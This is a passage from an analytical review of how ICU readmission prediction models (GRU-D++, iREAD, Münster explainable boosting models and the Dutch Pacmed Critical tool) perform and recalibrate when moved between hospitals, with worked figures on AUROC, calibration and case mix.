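| on 40% | – | – | 0.761 | 0.251 |
| on 50% | – | – | 0.765 | 0.258 |

GRU-D++ had an AUROC 0.033 higher than logistic regression in Boston but 0.003 lower in Chuncheon. Heo and colleagues write that GRU-D++ achieved the highest AUROC in external validation, but in their table both logistic regression and the older GRU-D did slightly better. Their main comparison is with SWIFT, a five-item score from 2008, which had an AUROC of 0.69 in Boston and 0.68 in Chuncheon. GRU-D++ clearly outperformed SWIFT in both places, but a hospital could get a similar improvement from logistic regression.

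The highest AUROCs in the Korean column are too close to rank the models. Chuncheon had only 343 events, so by a rough calculation the 95% margin of error on each AUROC is about 0.03 either way. The network's advantage disappeared, but the results don't show that regression is better.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell more than the AUROC. The AUPR of GRU-D++ dropped from 0.383 to 0.237, a loss of 38%, while that of logistic regression dropped 18%. AUPR normally falls when the outcome is rarer, but the outcome was about equally common in both hospitals. A smaller share of the network's flags would therefore be correct in Chuncheon.

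Laboratory results were missing much more often in the Korean data. On the day before discharge, bicarbonate was missing for 38% of patients in Chuncheon and 5% in Boston, and the white cell count for 17% and 5%. The decay weights in GRU-D++ come from Boston, where a missing test reflects the habits of Boston doctors. This may help explain why the model did not gain most in Chuncheon, as it should have if learning to fill gaps were a general skill.

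Some predictors were also related to the outcome differently in the two hospitals. In Boston, about 5% of patients had been on a ventilator in the last day, both among those who were later readmitted or died and among those who weren't. In Chuncheon, the figures were 12% and 2%. No model trained in Boston could have learned how strongly ventilation predicted the outcome in Korea. That applies to the regression too, so it doesn't explain why the network's performance fell more. A likelier reason is that a flexible model learns finer local patterns, which fail elsewhere. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of one European university hospital and MIMIC-IV that included readmission, came to that conclusion. It found that logistic regression and similar additive models transferred between the hospitals more reliably than boosted trees and a simple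 neural network.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished network on local patients. Heo and colleagues kept 40% of the Korean stays for testing, used 10% to choose between versions, and trained on between 10% and 50%. The AUROC rose steadily from 0.752 to 0.765 as the training share grew from about 490 stays to about 2,400. More local data plausibly helps, but the test set had only about 137 events, so the whole gain is well within the margin of error. The table also omits results on the same test patients for the original network and for a regression or network trained only on Korean stays. It is therefore unclear whether training first on Boston patients was any better than training on the 2,400 Korean stays alone.

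### What the reviewers asked for

In the published reviews of Heo and colleagues' paper, one reviewer asked for the sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at a chosen threshold, measures of calibration, and results by age group and type of ICU. The same reviewer asked how the team had set the "optimal threshold" shown as a dashed line in one figure. Another asked for separate results for readmission and death. In the second round, the reviewer with the longest list of comments wrote that the team had satisfactorily resolved every issue.

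The main text of the published paper contains none of those results. The dashed line still appears without an explanation. The team added details of the exclusions and the training, discussed why the AUROC fell, and expanded the list of limitations, which leaves decision thresholds, subgroups and separate outcomes to future studies. An early draft said that performance held up relatively well despite patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, and the reviewer asked for a number. The team could not reliably identify these patients in MIMIC-IV, so the final version drops the claim and lists their effect as an open question.

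A doctor in Chuncheon who wants to use the network can't tell from the paper whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% are readmitted to intensive care, how many patients a day the network would flag, or whether it works as well after surgery as after pneumonia.

### From Seoul to American hospitals

Lim and colleagues developed and internally validated their model, iREAD, on records of 70,842 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, using 2007–2018 for development and 2019–2021 for validation. Validating on later years is a harder test than a random split because it resembles a hospital running a finished model on later patients. They then tested iREAD on 43,237 patients from MIMIC-III and 90,271 ICU admissions from eICU, which covers 208 American hospitals.

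iREAD is an ensemble, a combination of models, and only half of it is a neural network. An LSTM goes through the measurements from the whole ICU stay, while a boosted-tree model works from statistical summaries. iREAD averages their two outputs with equal weight. Its 30 inputs are routine ones, such as age, length of stay, vital signs and blood tests.

The paper's abstract gives external AUROCs of 0.768 and 0.725, but these are for events at any time in the remaining hospital stay. For the 48-hour window in the title, the results were lower:

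| Model | Seoul | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| iREAD | 0.771 | 0.726 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 0.739 | 0.607 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.696 | 0.650 |
| SWIFT | 0.607 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| APACHE II (general severity score) | 0.589 | 0.700 | 0.676 |

iREAD kept first place in all three datasets, which GRU-D++ did not manage in Korea. But its lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.115 in Seoul to 0.030 in MIMIC-III and 0.036 in eICU. Its lead over APACHE II, a severity score from the 1980s, went from 0.182 to 0.010 in eICU, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.665–0.707 and 0.657–0.695). The paper nevertheless gives p < 0.001 for every comparison. The team drew 1,000 random resamples of the patients and ran a t-test on the resulting pairs of scores. That test treats each resample as new evidence, so more resamples make the p-value smaller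 without adding a single patient.

Lim and colleagues counted a return to the ICU, a death on the ward or a do-not-resuscitate order on the ward as an event, so the model partly predicts decisions to limit treatment. The outcome also differed slightly between datasets. Clinical experts checked the labels in Seoul, while the American labels came from automatic rules. In MIMIC-III, the team merged ICU stays less than 24 hours apart because they could not tell a readmission from a trip to the operating room. This excludes readmissions in the first half of the 48-hour window. Events within 48 hours followed 2.2% of discharges in both Seoul and MIMIC-III and 4.8% in eICU.

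Unlike Heo and colleagues, the team reported calibration, which they call almost perfect. The average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.047 in Seoul, 0.045 in MIMIC-III and 0.029 in eICU. The team had first adjusted the curves for the rarity of the outcome, so these figures can't be read as errors in the risk a clinician would see at the bedside, and they don't establish that iREAD's percentages are accurate in any of the three datasets. On an ordinary scale of risk, a gap of 4.7 percentage points would be about twice the average risk of 2.2%, and predicting 2.2% for every patient would do better.

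At a very high threshold, which leaves 99% of patients without an event unflagged, more than 40% of the flagged patients in Seoul were readmitted within 48 hours, compared with about 10% with the older scores. About 22 of every 1,000 discharges would lead to an event. If 40% of flags are correct, the model would raise about 16 flags per 1,000 discharges, six or seven of them correct, and miss about 16 of the 22 events. Such a threshold might suit a unit with very few follow-up staff.

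Lim and colleagues also deleted inputs at random and found that performance dropped by no more than 5%, even with 90% of the data removed. This is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a new hospital, where measurements are missing because of local habits rather than by chance.

### The Münster curves

Hegselmann and colleagues had 15,589 ICU stays from University Hospital Münster, of which 891 (5.7%) ended in the outcome within three days. Nearly all of these were returns to intensive care. The team's preferred model was an explainable boosting machine, which keeps the additive form of logistic regression but replaces each fixed weight with a curve:

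z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Boosted trees learn the shape of each curve f from the data, and the final step of logistic regression then converts the total, z, into a risk. A doctor can see from the age curve how much each age adds to z and delete the curve if it makes no sense, which isn't possible in a neural network because it has no such separate part.

The team reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80 curves, each for a single feature, then added five surfaces that each combined two features. Two senior physicians and the model's developer reviewed all 85 in four hours and removed 18. They removed five curves for a blood-clotting test because the hospital had begun to measure it differently in 2019, so the old curves no longer applied. Another curve contradicted ordinary medical knowledge by assigning a higher risk to patients with a middling proportion of red cells in their blood than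 to patients with a slightly lower proportion. They also removed all five surfaces because nobody could work out what they meant for a patient.

The reviewers found problems in 33 of the 85 parts but kept 15 of those, partly because they had no firm rule for what to exclude. They noticed that they tended to invent explanations for odd curves and to trust the algorithm more when a curve was harder to understand. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have chosen differently.

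The team also credits the inspection with improving the model, but their figures don't support that. The AUROC rose from 0.646 with all 85 parts to 0.680 after the inspection. The 80 single curves had already scored 0.681 before the team added the surfaces, so removing the surfaces accounts for the gain. Removing 13 of the curves as well barely changed the AUROC and lowered the AUPR slightly, from 0.130 to 0.119. The better argument for the inspection is that it caught the change in the clotting test with almost no loss in AUROC.

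On the most recent patients, boosted trees scored 0.665, the general severity score SAPS II 0.607, the recurrent network 0.594 and logistic regression 0.587. The network did worse than SAPS II even though it processed the measurements in order, while the others used summaries. In Boston, Heo and colleagues' recurrent networks did better than boosted trees. The Münster dataset had fewer than a third as many stays as the Boston one, and its records were older and messier. A network needs more data than a simpler model to learn the same pattern. None of the Münster models would be of much use to doctors. At a threshold that caught half of the events, one in nine flags from the inspected model was correct.

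The paper reports an "external validation" on MIMIC-IV, with an AUROC of 0.760 for the explainable model and 0.772 for boosted trees. The team trained both models again on Boston patients, so this tested whether the method and the choice of inputs worked on a second dataset, and was not external validation in the usual sense. The curves in the Boston version were new, and the paper does not describe anyone inspecting them. It is unknown how the finished Münster model would rank patients in Boston. The team did not try the recurrent network there.

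### Different patients or a worse model

GRU-D++'s AUROC fell from 0.802 to 0.756, but part of that fall may reflect a difference in case mix, meaning how old and how ill a hospital's patients are and what is wrong with them. Patients who differ a lot are easier to rank, so AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model.

A model that predicts every patient's risk correctly can still have a lower AUROC in a second hospital if the patients' risks there are closer together. In a hypothetical example, half of the patients in hospital A have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 12%, while in hospital B half have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 9%. The average risk is 7% in both. In A, the higher-risk half includes 86% of the patients with the outcome and 47% of those without it, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. In B, the shares are 64% and 49%, and the AUROC is 0.58, which is 0.11 lower.

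The opposite can happen too. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, trained neural networks on Dutch, Swiss and two American data sources and tested each network on all four. They predicted death, kidney injury and sepsis, not readmission. A sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.749 there and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, so it seemed to travel perfectly. But a network trained on MIMIC-IV itself reached 0.824. The change in AUROC has two parts:

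home − abroad = (home − local) + (local − abroad)

0.749 − 0.769 = (0.749 − 0.824) + (0.824 − 0.769)

The first bracket, −0.075, reflects how much easier the task was in Boston, because of the patients, the records or the way the team defined sepsis in each source. The second, 0.055, is the performance lost by using the eICU network in Boston instead of a model trained there. A hospital needs this second figure, and can only get it by training a model of the same kind on its own patients.

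The main results of the three readmission projects don't compare a transferred model with one trained locally. Heo and colleagues transferred a model to Korea but didn't train one there from scratch. Hegselmann and colleagues trained models locally in both places, without transferring any. Lim and colleagues trained and tested iREAD on every combination of their datasets, but their main text describes the results only in words. It reports that a model trained on eICU did well on MIMIC-III, that the reverse worked less well, and that the Seoul dataset differed from both.

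Testing simpler models on the same patients can partly show whether a fall in performance came from the model or the patients. Logistic regression lost 0.010 on Korean patients, while GRU-D++ lost 0.046. If those patients were just harder to rank, logistic regression should have dropped substantially too. APACHE II rose from 0.589 in Seoul to 0.676 in eICU, while iREAD fell from 0.771 to 0.686, so the American patients were not harder to rank by severity. Both comparisons suggest that a good part of each fall came from the model, but neither proves it, because case mix can affect two models differently.

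### How typical these falls are

The best benchmark comes from models that predict other ICU outcomes. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models for death, sepsis and other acute deterioration, excluding readmission. Only 84 had tested the model on a hospital outside the training data. In those tests, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), and about half showed a fall of more than 0.05. Individual results ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140. By comparison, the falls for GRU-D++ in Chuncheon (0.046) and iREAD in MIMIC-III (0.045) are typical, and the fall for iREAD in eICU (0.085) is fairly large.

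The average may overstate how well these models work in new hospitals. Teams that expect a poor result have less reason to run the test, and AUROC can stay fairly high even when a model's warnings are not useful. The review cites a 2019 sepsis competition in which the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but the models there scored worse than making no predictions at all on a measure that rewarded timely warnings. Four in five of the externally validated studies, and all three readmission projects, used MIMIC. Its data come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so tests in a second hospital very often involve that same hospital.

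Training on several hospitals helps somewhat. In the 2023 experiments, networks trained on three sources and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best network trained on a single source. The worst transfer from a single source, from Amsterdam to eICU for kidney injury, reduced performance by 0.21. A hospital can't know in advance which single source would work best, so pooling is the safer choice. But pooled networks often overestimated risk, so a new hospital would still have to recalibrate them. Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five training methods designed to help networks generalize to new hospitals, and none was consistently better than simple pooling.

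Readmission may depend on local conditions more than death or kidney injury does, because a patient is readmitted only if a doctor decides on it and a bed is free. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. Models built on data from many hospitals did much worse at a single site than models built at that site with the same method and inputs. The study's explanation is that the outcome depends on local beds, nurses, doctors and protocols. These also affect who returns to an adult ICU.

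A local model is a fair comparison only if the hospital has enough patients to train one. Chuncheon had 343 events in seven years, and the recurrent network in Münster performed poorly with 891. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* recommends simple local models where data are limited, complex ones only where a hospital has abundant data of its own, and outside models or data only where local data are scarce or absent. Based on the Korean figures, a small hospital should start with a logistic regression and require any imported network to outperform it on the hospital's own patients. The developers of the readmission tool now used in three Dutch hospitals built a version from each hospital's own records, an approach that *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* describes as slow and expensive.

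## A discharge tool moved between Dutch hospitals

Pacmed Critical, made by the Amsterdam software company Pacmed, estimates the chance that a patient who moves from intensive care to a ward will return to intensive care or die within seven days. It uses boosted decision trees, not a neural network. Researchers have compared it with models trained locally at several Dutch hospitals, a comparison missing from the main results of the neural-network studies.

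### From one Amsterdam unit to the Santeon hospitals

ICU doctors at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital, built the first version with Pacmed's data scientists. *Explainable Machine Learning on AmsterdamUMCdb for ICU Discharge Decision Support* (2021) reports training it on 14,105 admissions from 2004 to 2016 and testing it on 3,929 later ones. The AUROC was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.81). At an alert threshold of 6%, sensitivity was 72%, specificity 70% and positive predictive value 15%, so the model would flag about a third of all patients. The paper uses the model's own risk curves, not observed results in patients, to estimate that different discharge decisions could cut the risk of readmission or death by 14% in relative terms.

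Mattia Fornasa, a Pacmed data scientist, told the Dutch news site SmartHealth (2020) that moving the model was harder than its makers had expected. Pacmed staff later told SmartHealth (2022) that a hospital could not use the Amsterdam algorithm unchanged, and that each hospital gets a configuration calibrated on its own data.

In April 2022, SmartHealth (2022) named OLVG, Maasstad and St. Antonius as the first users of the discharge tool within Santeon, a group of seven teaching hospitals. That August, NL Times' *Amsterdam hospital to use AI to guide ICU discharges in world's first* (2022) reported that Amsterdam UMC would also use it. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reported that the tool was part of clinical practice in three Dutch hospitals by 2025.

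As of late 2026, it is uncertain how many hospitals show the tool's readmission score to their doctors. In August, ICT&health's *Explainable AI helps doctors assess safe ICU discharge* (2026) described an introduction within Santeon since 2023 and a scaling phase from 2024, but put Amsterdam UMC's work with Pacmed in the past tense. ICT&health's *Santeon project AI in the ICU enters new phase* calls the earlier Amsterdam use a research setting. In June 2026, Wilman, in *OLVG sluit nieuwe deal met AI-onderneming voor intensievere samenwerking* (2026), reported that OLVG, one of the early users, had widened its contract with Pacmed from ICU decision support to capacity planning, starting with a forecast of bed occupancy and staffing for its cardiac emergency and monitoring units. Days later, Wilman, in *Ziekenhuis BovenIJ* (2026), reported a capacity project at another hospital. Leiden University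 Medical Center, which tested and retrained the tool, has since developed a different model that sorts patients into five risk groups, but doctors there don't use the new model yet.

Many of the people who have studied Pacmed Critical have a stake in it. Amsterdam UMC is entitled to royalties from Pacmed. Two people who worked for the company co-wrote the Leiden study, and the three-hospital study's lead author worked there part-time. Two health insurers funded the collaboration between Pacmed and Santeon. The Leiden researchers who did not work for Pacmed declared no conflicts and put their analysis code online, and both studies report results that a vendor would not welcome. The ties may matter more for the questions both papers leave out, such as how a plain logistic regression would have performed on the same patients.

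### Retraining in Leiden

*Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (De Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023) used records of 10,052 ICU admissions in Leiden from 2011 to 2019, of which 577 (5.7%) were followed by readmission or unexpected death within seven days. The study excluded 2,198 patients who went to a medium care unit, where monitoring is nearly as close as in the ICU, and 220 in palliative care. It also left out 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the patients and the care.

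The team tested every version on the same patients from 2018 and 2019. This group had 1,838 admissions with 92 events, according to *From code to clinic*, the thesis version of the study (De Hond, 2023). The team first ran the Amsterdam model unchanged. They then trained on Leiden records up to 2015, on records up to 2017, and finally on all years with cross-validation, which scores each patient with a version trained on other patients.

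| Model | AUROC (95% confidence interval) | Calibration intercept before recalibration | Calibration slope before recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam model, unchanged | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.61 | 1.05 |
| Trained on Leiden 2011–2015 | 0.79 (0.76–0.82) | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Trained on Leiden 2011–2017 | 0.79 (0.76–0.83) | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Trained on Leiden 2011–2019 | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) | 0.41 | 0.77 |

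Splitting the fall in AUROC as before, into the difficulty of the patients and the loss from using an outside model, gives

0.78 − 0.72 = (0.78 − 0.79) + (0.79 − 0.72).

Leiden's patients were no harder to rank by risk than Amsterdam's, so the whole drop in performance came from the model. Data from the 5,802 stays up to 2015 were enough to correct it, and adding another 2,412 stays made no visible difference.

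The team retrained the model by fitting new trees with Amsterdam's method rather than adjusting the old ones. They also dropped two inputs that Leiden had not recorded consistently, urea and the cough reflex, and added lactate, a dialysis setting and the patient's specialty. The gain of 0.07 therefore reflects both the new trees and the new inputs, and the team did not measure their effects separately.

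De Hond and colleagues could not determine why the Amsterdam model did worse. The two hospitals' patients were similar in age, sex and weight, and about 70% in each had received drugs to support blood pressure. The thesis's list of inputs shows differences in laboratory data that are possible explanations. Leiden had measured troponin, a marker of heart damage, in 49% of patients on the last day, compared with 20% in Amsterdam. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, was available for 91% of patients in Leiden and 46% in Amsterdam.

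Median urine output over the last day is listed as 1,555 in Amsterdam and −1,251 in Leiden, apparently because Leiden's system stores fluid leaving the body as a negative number. The team describes a careful mapping between the two record systems and may well have reversed the sign before the test. If they didn't, a split such as "urine above 800?" would have sent every Leiden patient down the branch meant for patients with failing kidneys.

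### Good ranking, wrong percentages

The last two columns of the table describe calibration on the scale of log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the total z that logistic regression turns into a risk. The intercept is the shift in log-odds that would make the average prediction match the observed rate. It should be 0, and a positive value means the model underestimates risk. The slope should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

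The Amsterdam model's intercept of 0.61 means that the odds of the outcome in Leiden were e^0.61, or 1.8, times what the model predicted. About 5% of these patients had the outcome, so the predictions must have averaged around 3%. The slope was close to 1, so adding a constant to the predicted log-odds would have fixed most of the problem. The Leiden-trained models ranked patients better but had slopes of about 0.76, which is usually a sign of overfitting. They also underestimated risk, so they needed recalibration even though they were trained locally.

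De Hond and colleagues recalibrated all four with isotonic regression. This method orders patients by predicted risk and fits the observed rates with a series of steps, each higher than the last. It then replaces each patient's prediction with the rate for the step it falls on. After recalibration, every intercept was within 0.1 of 0 and every slope within 0.05 of 1.

The paper doesn't state which patients the team used to fit the staircase. In the thesis, all four AUROCs rise by 0.01 after recalibration. Changing the predicted risks without changing the order of the patients would not raise the AUROC. A staircase can raise it if it is fitted to the same patients it is tested on, because it gives the same risk to neighbouring patients whom the model had ranked in the wrong order. That suggests the team used the 2018–2019 patients for both fitting and testing. If so, near-perfect calibration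 was almost guaranteed, and it is little evidence of how well calibrated the model would be for the following year's patients.

The study also reports net benefit, which credits true flags and deducts false ones at an exchange rate set by the threshold, t:

net benefit = (true flags / patients) − (false flags / patients) × t / (1 − t).

At a 10% threshold, nine false flags cancel one true flag in the net benefit calculation. The retrained model had a net benefit of 0.015 and the recalibrated Amsterdam model about 0.01, a difference of five true flags per 1,000 discharges after deducting for false flags. The net benefits reported at a 5% threshold, 0.035 and about 0.03, look too high. When 5% of patients have the outcome, net benefit at that threshold is 0.05 times the gap between sensitivity and the share of other patients flagged. A value of 0.035 therefore requires a gap of 70 percentage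 points, which would normally mean an AUROC of at least 0.85. In Amsterdam, the gap was 42 points at a 6% threshold. The paper also presents net benefit as a reduction in readmissions and deaths. That would be correct only if keeping flagged patients in the ICU prevented all of those events.

### Every model on every hospital's patients

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* covers 44,837 patients: 19,417 from OLVG in Amsterdam, 15,328 from Amsterdam UMC and 10,092 from Maasstad in Rotterdam. The researchers trained boosted trees with 52 inputs on each hospital's records, and a pooled model on OLVG and Maasstad together, which they tested on Amsterdam UMC. The outcome was again readmission or death within seven days. The study excluded, among others, patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Each figure below is an average AUROC over five splits of the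 data.

| Test patients | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Amsterdam UMC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.692 |
| OLVG | 0.689 | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.710 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.711 | 0.765 |

The Maasstad model seems to travel to Amsterdam UMC almost unharmed, from 0.709 to 0.697. The local comparison corrects that impression:

0.709 − 0.697 = (0.709 − 0.765) + (0.765 − 0.697).

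Amsterdam's patients were easier to rank by risk, which hid an AUROC loss of 0.068 from using the Maasstad model there instead of a local one. In the other direction, the Amsterdam model's AUROC fell by 0.073 at Maasstad, but it scored only 0.017 below the local model. A hospital that looked only at the change in AUROC would have misjudged the effect of using an outside model in both cases.

The hospitals differed mainly in heart surgery. Maasstad does none, while roughly half the patients at the other two are cardiac surgery patients. The pooled model trailed the local model by 0.054 across all Amsterdam patients, but when the team tested the two groups separately, the gap was only 0.014 among cardiac surgery patients and 0.016 among the others.

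The two results are consistent because AUROC compares every patient who had the outcome with every patient who did not. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, about half of these pairs in Amsterdam consist of one cardiac surgery patient and one other patient, and the pooled model's AUROC on those mixed pairs was about 0.09 lower than the local model's. The pooled model ranked patients reasonably well within each group but placed the cardiac surgery group too high relative to the rest. The study attributes the weaker overall performance to overestimated risks for all Amsterdam patients. A uniform overestimate would not change the ranking, so the AUROC must have been lower because the overestimate was uneven.

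The Amsterdam model seems to have learned the difference indirectly. Its most influential input was whether the laboratory had measured creatine kinase-MB, an enzyme that damaged heart muscle releases. The test probably served as a marker for recent heart surgery, and so for low risk. Once the team removed cardiac surgery patients, albumin, a blood protein that tends to be low in severe illness, became the most influential input, as it was in the other hospitals' models. The enzyme test works as a marker only as long as doctors order it in the same way.

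### Recalibrating by type of surgery

The team deliberately left the models uncalibrated, so the average predictions show how far off each would be on arrival.

| Patients | Observed | Maasstad model | OLVG model | Pooled model | Amsterdam UMC model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam UMC, all | 5.9% | 6.8% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Amsterdam UMC, cardiac surgery | 2.2% | 6.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% | 3.2% |
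| Amsterdam UMC, other | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.3% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| OLVG, cardiac surgery | 4.3% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| OLVG, other | 10.8% | 6.7% | 9.9% | 9.2% | 8.4% |

Models from other hospitals overestimated the risk for Amsterdam's cardiac surgery patients three- to fourfold. Inexperience with such patients explains the Maasstad model's overestimate, but the OLVG model's was the worst, even though OLVG does a great deal of heart surgery. According to the study, OLVG operates mostly with minimally invasive techniques, and each hospital has its own strict protocol for admitting these patients to the ICU and discharging them. The Maasstad model's average prediction for all Amsterdam patients was less than one percentage point too high, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. It predicted nearly three times the actual risk for one half of the patients and underestimated the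 risk for the other half. Amsterdam's own model was almost exact overall, but it predicted a 3.2% risk for cardiac surgery patients, when the actual figure was 2.2%.

The obvious remedy for the pooled model is to lower all its predictions until the average is right. The log-odds of 8.1% are −2.43 and those of 5.9% are −2.77, so the shift is −0.34. This multiplies every patient's odds by e^−0.34, or 0.71. Applied to the group averages, it gives:

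| Amsterdam UMC patients | Pooled model | After a shift of −0.34 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Cardiac surgery | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Other | 9.3% | 6.8% | 9.2% |

The correction makes the average prediction right, but the predictions for both groups are still wrong. The predicted risk for cardiac surgery patients is still more than twice their actual risk. For the other patients, predictions were almost exact before the correction and are now a quarter too low. Someone recovering from pneumonia with a correct predicted risk of 8% would drop to 5.8%, below the 6% threshold from the 2021 paper. These figures are approximate because they use group averages. Risks vary within each group, and log-odds don't average the way percentages do, so the shift needed in practice would be somewhat larger than 0.34.

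A separate shift for each group works better, about −1.18 for cardiac surgery patients and about −0.01 for the others. Ordinary recalibration leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, but separate shifts move one group relative to the other, so they should also recover some of the AUROC lost on pairs of patients from different groups. The study did not test this.

Leiden's results show the same problem in a different group of patients. After a single recalibration for all patients, the Amsterdam model was right on average in Leiden, but de Hond reports calibration intercepts of −0.30 for surgical patients and 1.09 for cardiology patients, whose actual odds were therefore about three times the predicted odds. The final Leiden model, which used specialty as an input, had intercepts of 0.01 and 0.50 for the same groups. The cardiology group had only 69 patients, so both of its intercepts are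 very uncertain.

This kind of recalibration is less reliable in small groups. When the outcome is rare, the 95% margin of error on a shift is about 2 / √(number of events). Leiden's 92 events give ±0.21, which matches the interval the study reports. The roughly 32 events among cardiac surgery patients in an Amsterdam test set give ±0.35, which is precise enough to show that a shift of −1.18 is needed. With eight events the margin would be ±0.7, and a hospital could easily replace one error with another. It makes sense to recalibrate separately only for groups that are large or that doctors have a clear reason to think are different, and to leave the score off for groups where nobody can check it.

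### Scoring unfamiliar patients

The three-hospital team also tried to detect patients for whom a model might be unreliable. For this they used an autoencoder, the only neural network in the study. An autoencoder squeezes a patient's inputs through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild them. It can do this only by relying on patterns it learned from its training patients, so it rebuilds familiar patients well and unusual ones badly. The size of the error is the out-of-distribution score, commonly calculated as

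score = (1/m) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²,

where m is the number of inputs, xⱼ is the patient's value for input j and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, both in standard deviations. Suppose there are only two inputs. If the network rebuilds a heart rate of 0.5 as 0.4 and a marker for a cardiac test of 3.0 as 0.2, the score is (0.01 + 7.84) / 2 = 3.9, nearly all of it from the cardiac test.

The team trained one autoencoder per hospital and compared the autoencoders' scores for the same patients. On OLVG's patients, the correlation between the Maasstad and OLVG autoencoders' scores was only 0.48, but it rose to 0.87 without cardiac surgery patients. Comparing the scores thus revealed the main difference between the two hospitals' patients from the inputs alone.

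The score was much less useful for finding bad predictions. In Amsterdam, the outside models ranked patients about equally well at low and high scores, so the score did not identify the patients for whom they did worse than the local model. Performance dropped for every model only among patients with scores above the 99th percentile, about 30 of the 3,027 in a test set. The study suggests warning doctors when a patient's score is high, so that they can treat the prediction with caution or ignore it, which seems sensible for that 1%. But a high score may also reflect differences in record-keeping, since the hospitals took measurements at different intervals and two of them recorded creatine kinase-MB differently.

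An autoencoder also doesn't use outcomes, so it can flag an unusual patient but not an ordinary-looking one whose risk differs because the hospital works differently. The training data for OLVG's autoencoder included thousands of cardiac surgery patients, so it would probably classify many of Amsterdam's as typical, yet OLVG's model gave them a risk of 8.5% instead of 2.2%. Only a comparison with local outcomes can reveal this kind of error.

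### What applies to neural networks

Recalibration adjusts the predicted risk, so it works the same way whether boosted trees or a neural network produced the prediction. The problem with cardiac surgery should affect a neural network too, because no method can learn from Maasstad's records how patients fare after heart surgery in Amsterdam. A network can also pick up a local habit, such as the enzyme test, as easily as boosted trees can.

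The losses may differ in size for a neural network. Boosted trees treat all values beyond their last split alike, which limits how far an impossible input can shift the predicted risk. A network's output can keep changing as a value moves further from the training data, so a reversed sign or wrong unit could do more harm. A hospital can also fine-tune an existing network, whereas the Leiden team trained new trees. Their success with 5,802 stays does not indicate how many a network would need, and the Münster network did poorly with a larger dataset.

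### One pooled model or repeated local tests

With a pooled model, hospitals would not have to build their own. At both hospitals that contributed data, it ranked patients as well as the local model did. It could also help hospitals with too few patients to train a model. The three-hospital study estimates that a model with 52 inputs needs 7,300 to 8,800 patients, which corresponds to the old rule of ten events per input. Leiden, a large university hospital, had about 1,100 eligible admissions a year and would need seven or eight years to collect that many. Leiden's early success with fewer patients suggests that the rule is not strict, but a small hospital would still need a long time to collect enough data.

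Pooling barely helped a hospital outside the pool. In Amsterdam, the pooled model reached 0.711 and the OLVG-only model 0.705, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. The local model reached 0.765. According to the study, pooling a wider range of hospitals should help more. The 2023 experiments with pooled neural networks partly support this, but those networks often overestimated risk, as the pooled trees did here. Results from two hospitals in the same country are also weak evidence for a general product.

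In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that external validation cannot establish that a model is safe or useful in the next hospital, because patients and practices differ between places and change over time. They think each hospital should test a model on its own patients before deployment and regularly while it is in use.

The Dutch results strongly support them on the first point. Good results in Maasstad and OLVG would not have revealed the problem with cardiac surgery patients in Amsterdam, and testing in a fourth hospital might have revealed a problem with some other group instead. But repeated testing doesn't supply a model to test, and it is slow where events are rare. A unit with 500 discharges a year and a 6% event rate collects 30 events a year, enough to estimate the overall shift to within about 0.37. Within a year, the unit would notice that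 risks were three times too high, but it could easily miss the error of 0.34 in the pooled model's average.

Pooling and local testing are therefore compatible. A hospital like Maasstad, where every imported model came within 0.02 of the local one, has little reason to train its own model, provided it checks the predicted percentages. OLVG's model ranked Maasstad's patients almost exactly as the local model did, but predicted an average risk of 9.5% when the observed rate was 7.1%. Amsterdam UMC, with 15,328 patients and an unusually low-risk cardiac surgery group, gained 0.054 from training its own model. A hospital needs its own outcome data, broken down by type of patient, to know whether it can use an imported model or would benefit from training its own.

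## Patients for whom the score may be wrong

The Dutch teams judged their models against recorded readmissions and deaths. Death is a fairly objective outcome, but a patient is readmitted only if somebody notices the deterioration, a doctor decides that intensive treatment is right, and a bed is free. If any of these happens less often for some group of patients, the records will understate how often that group deteriorates, and a model trained on them will understate the group's risk.

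### Who gets a bed back

Bed supply affects who gets into intensive care. The Hospitalist summarizes a 2012 study by Stelfox and colleagues of hospital patients who had suddenly deteriorated. When more than two ICU beds were free, 21.4% of these patients went to intensive care, compared with 11.6% when none was free. Changes in the goals of care were also more common when the ICU was full (14.9% against 8.5%), mostly towards less aggressive treatment. Hospital mortality did not vary with the number of free beds, so some of the extra admissions may have done little good. A model trained on such records would learn the effects of bed supply as well as those of illness.

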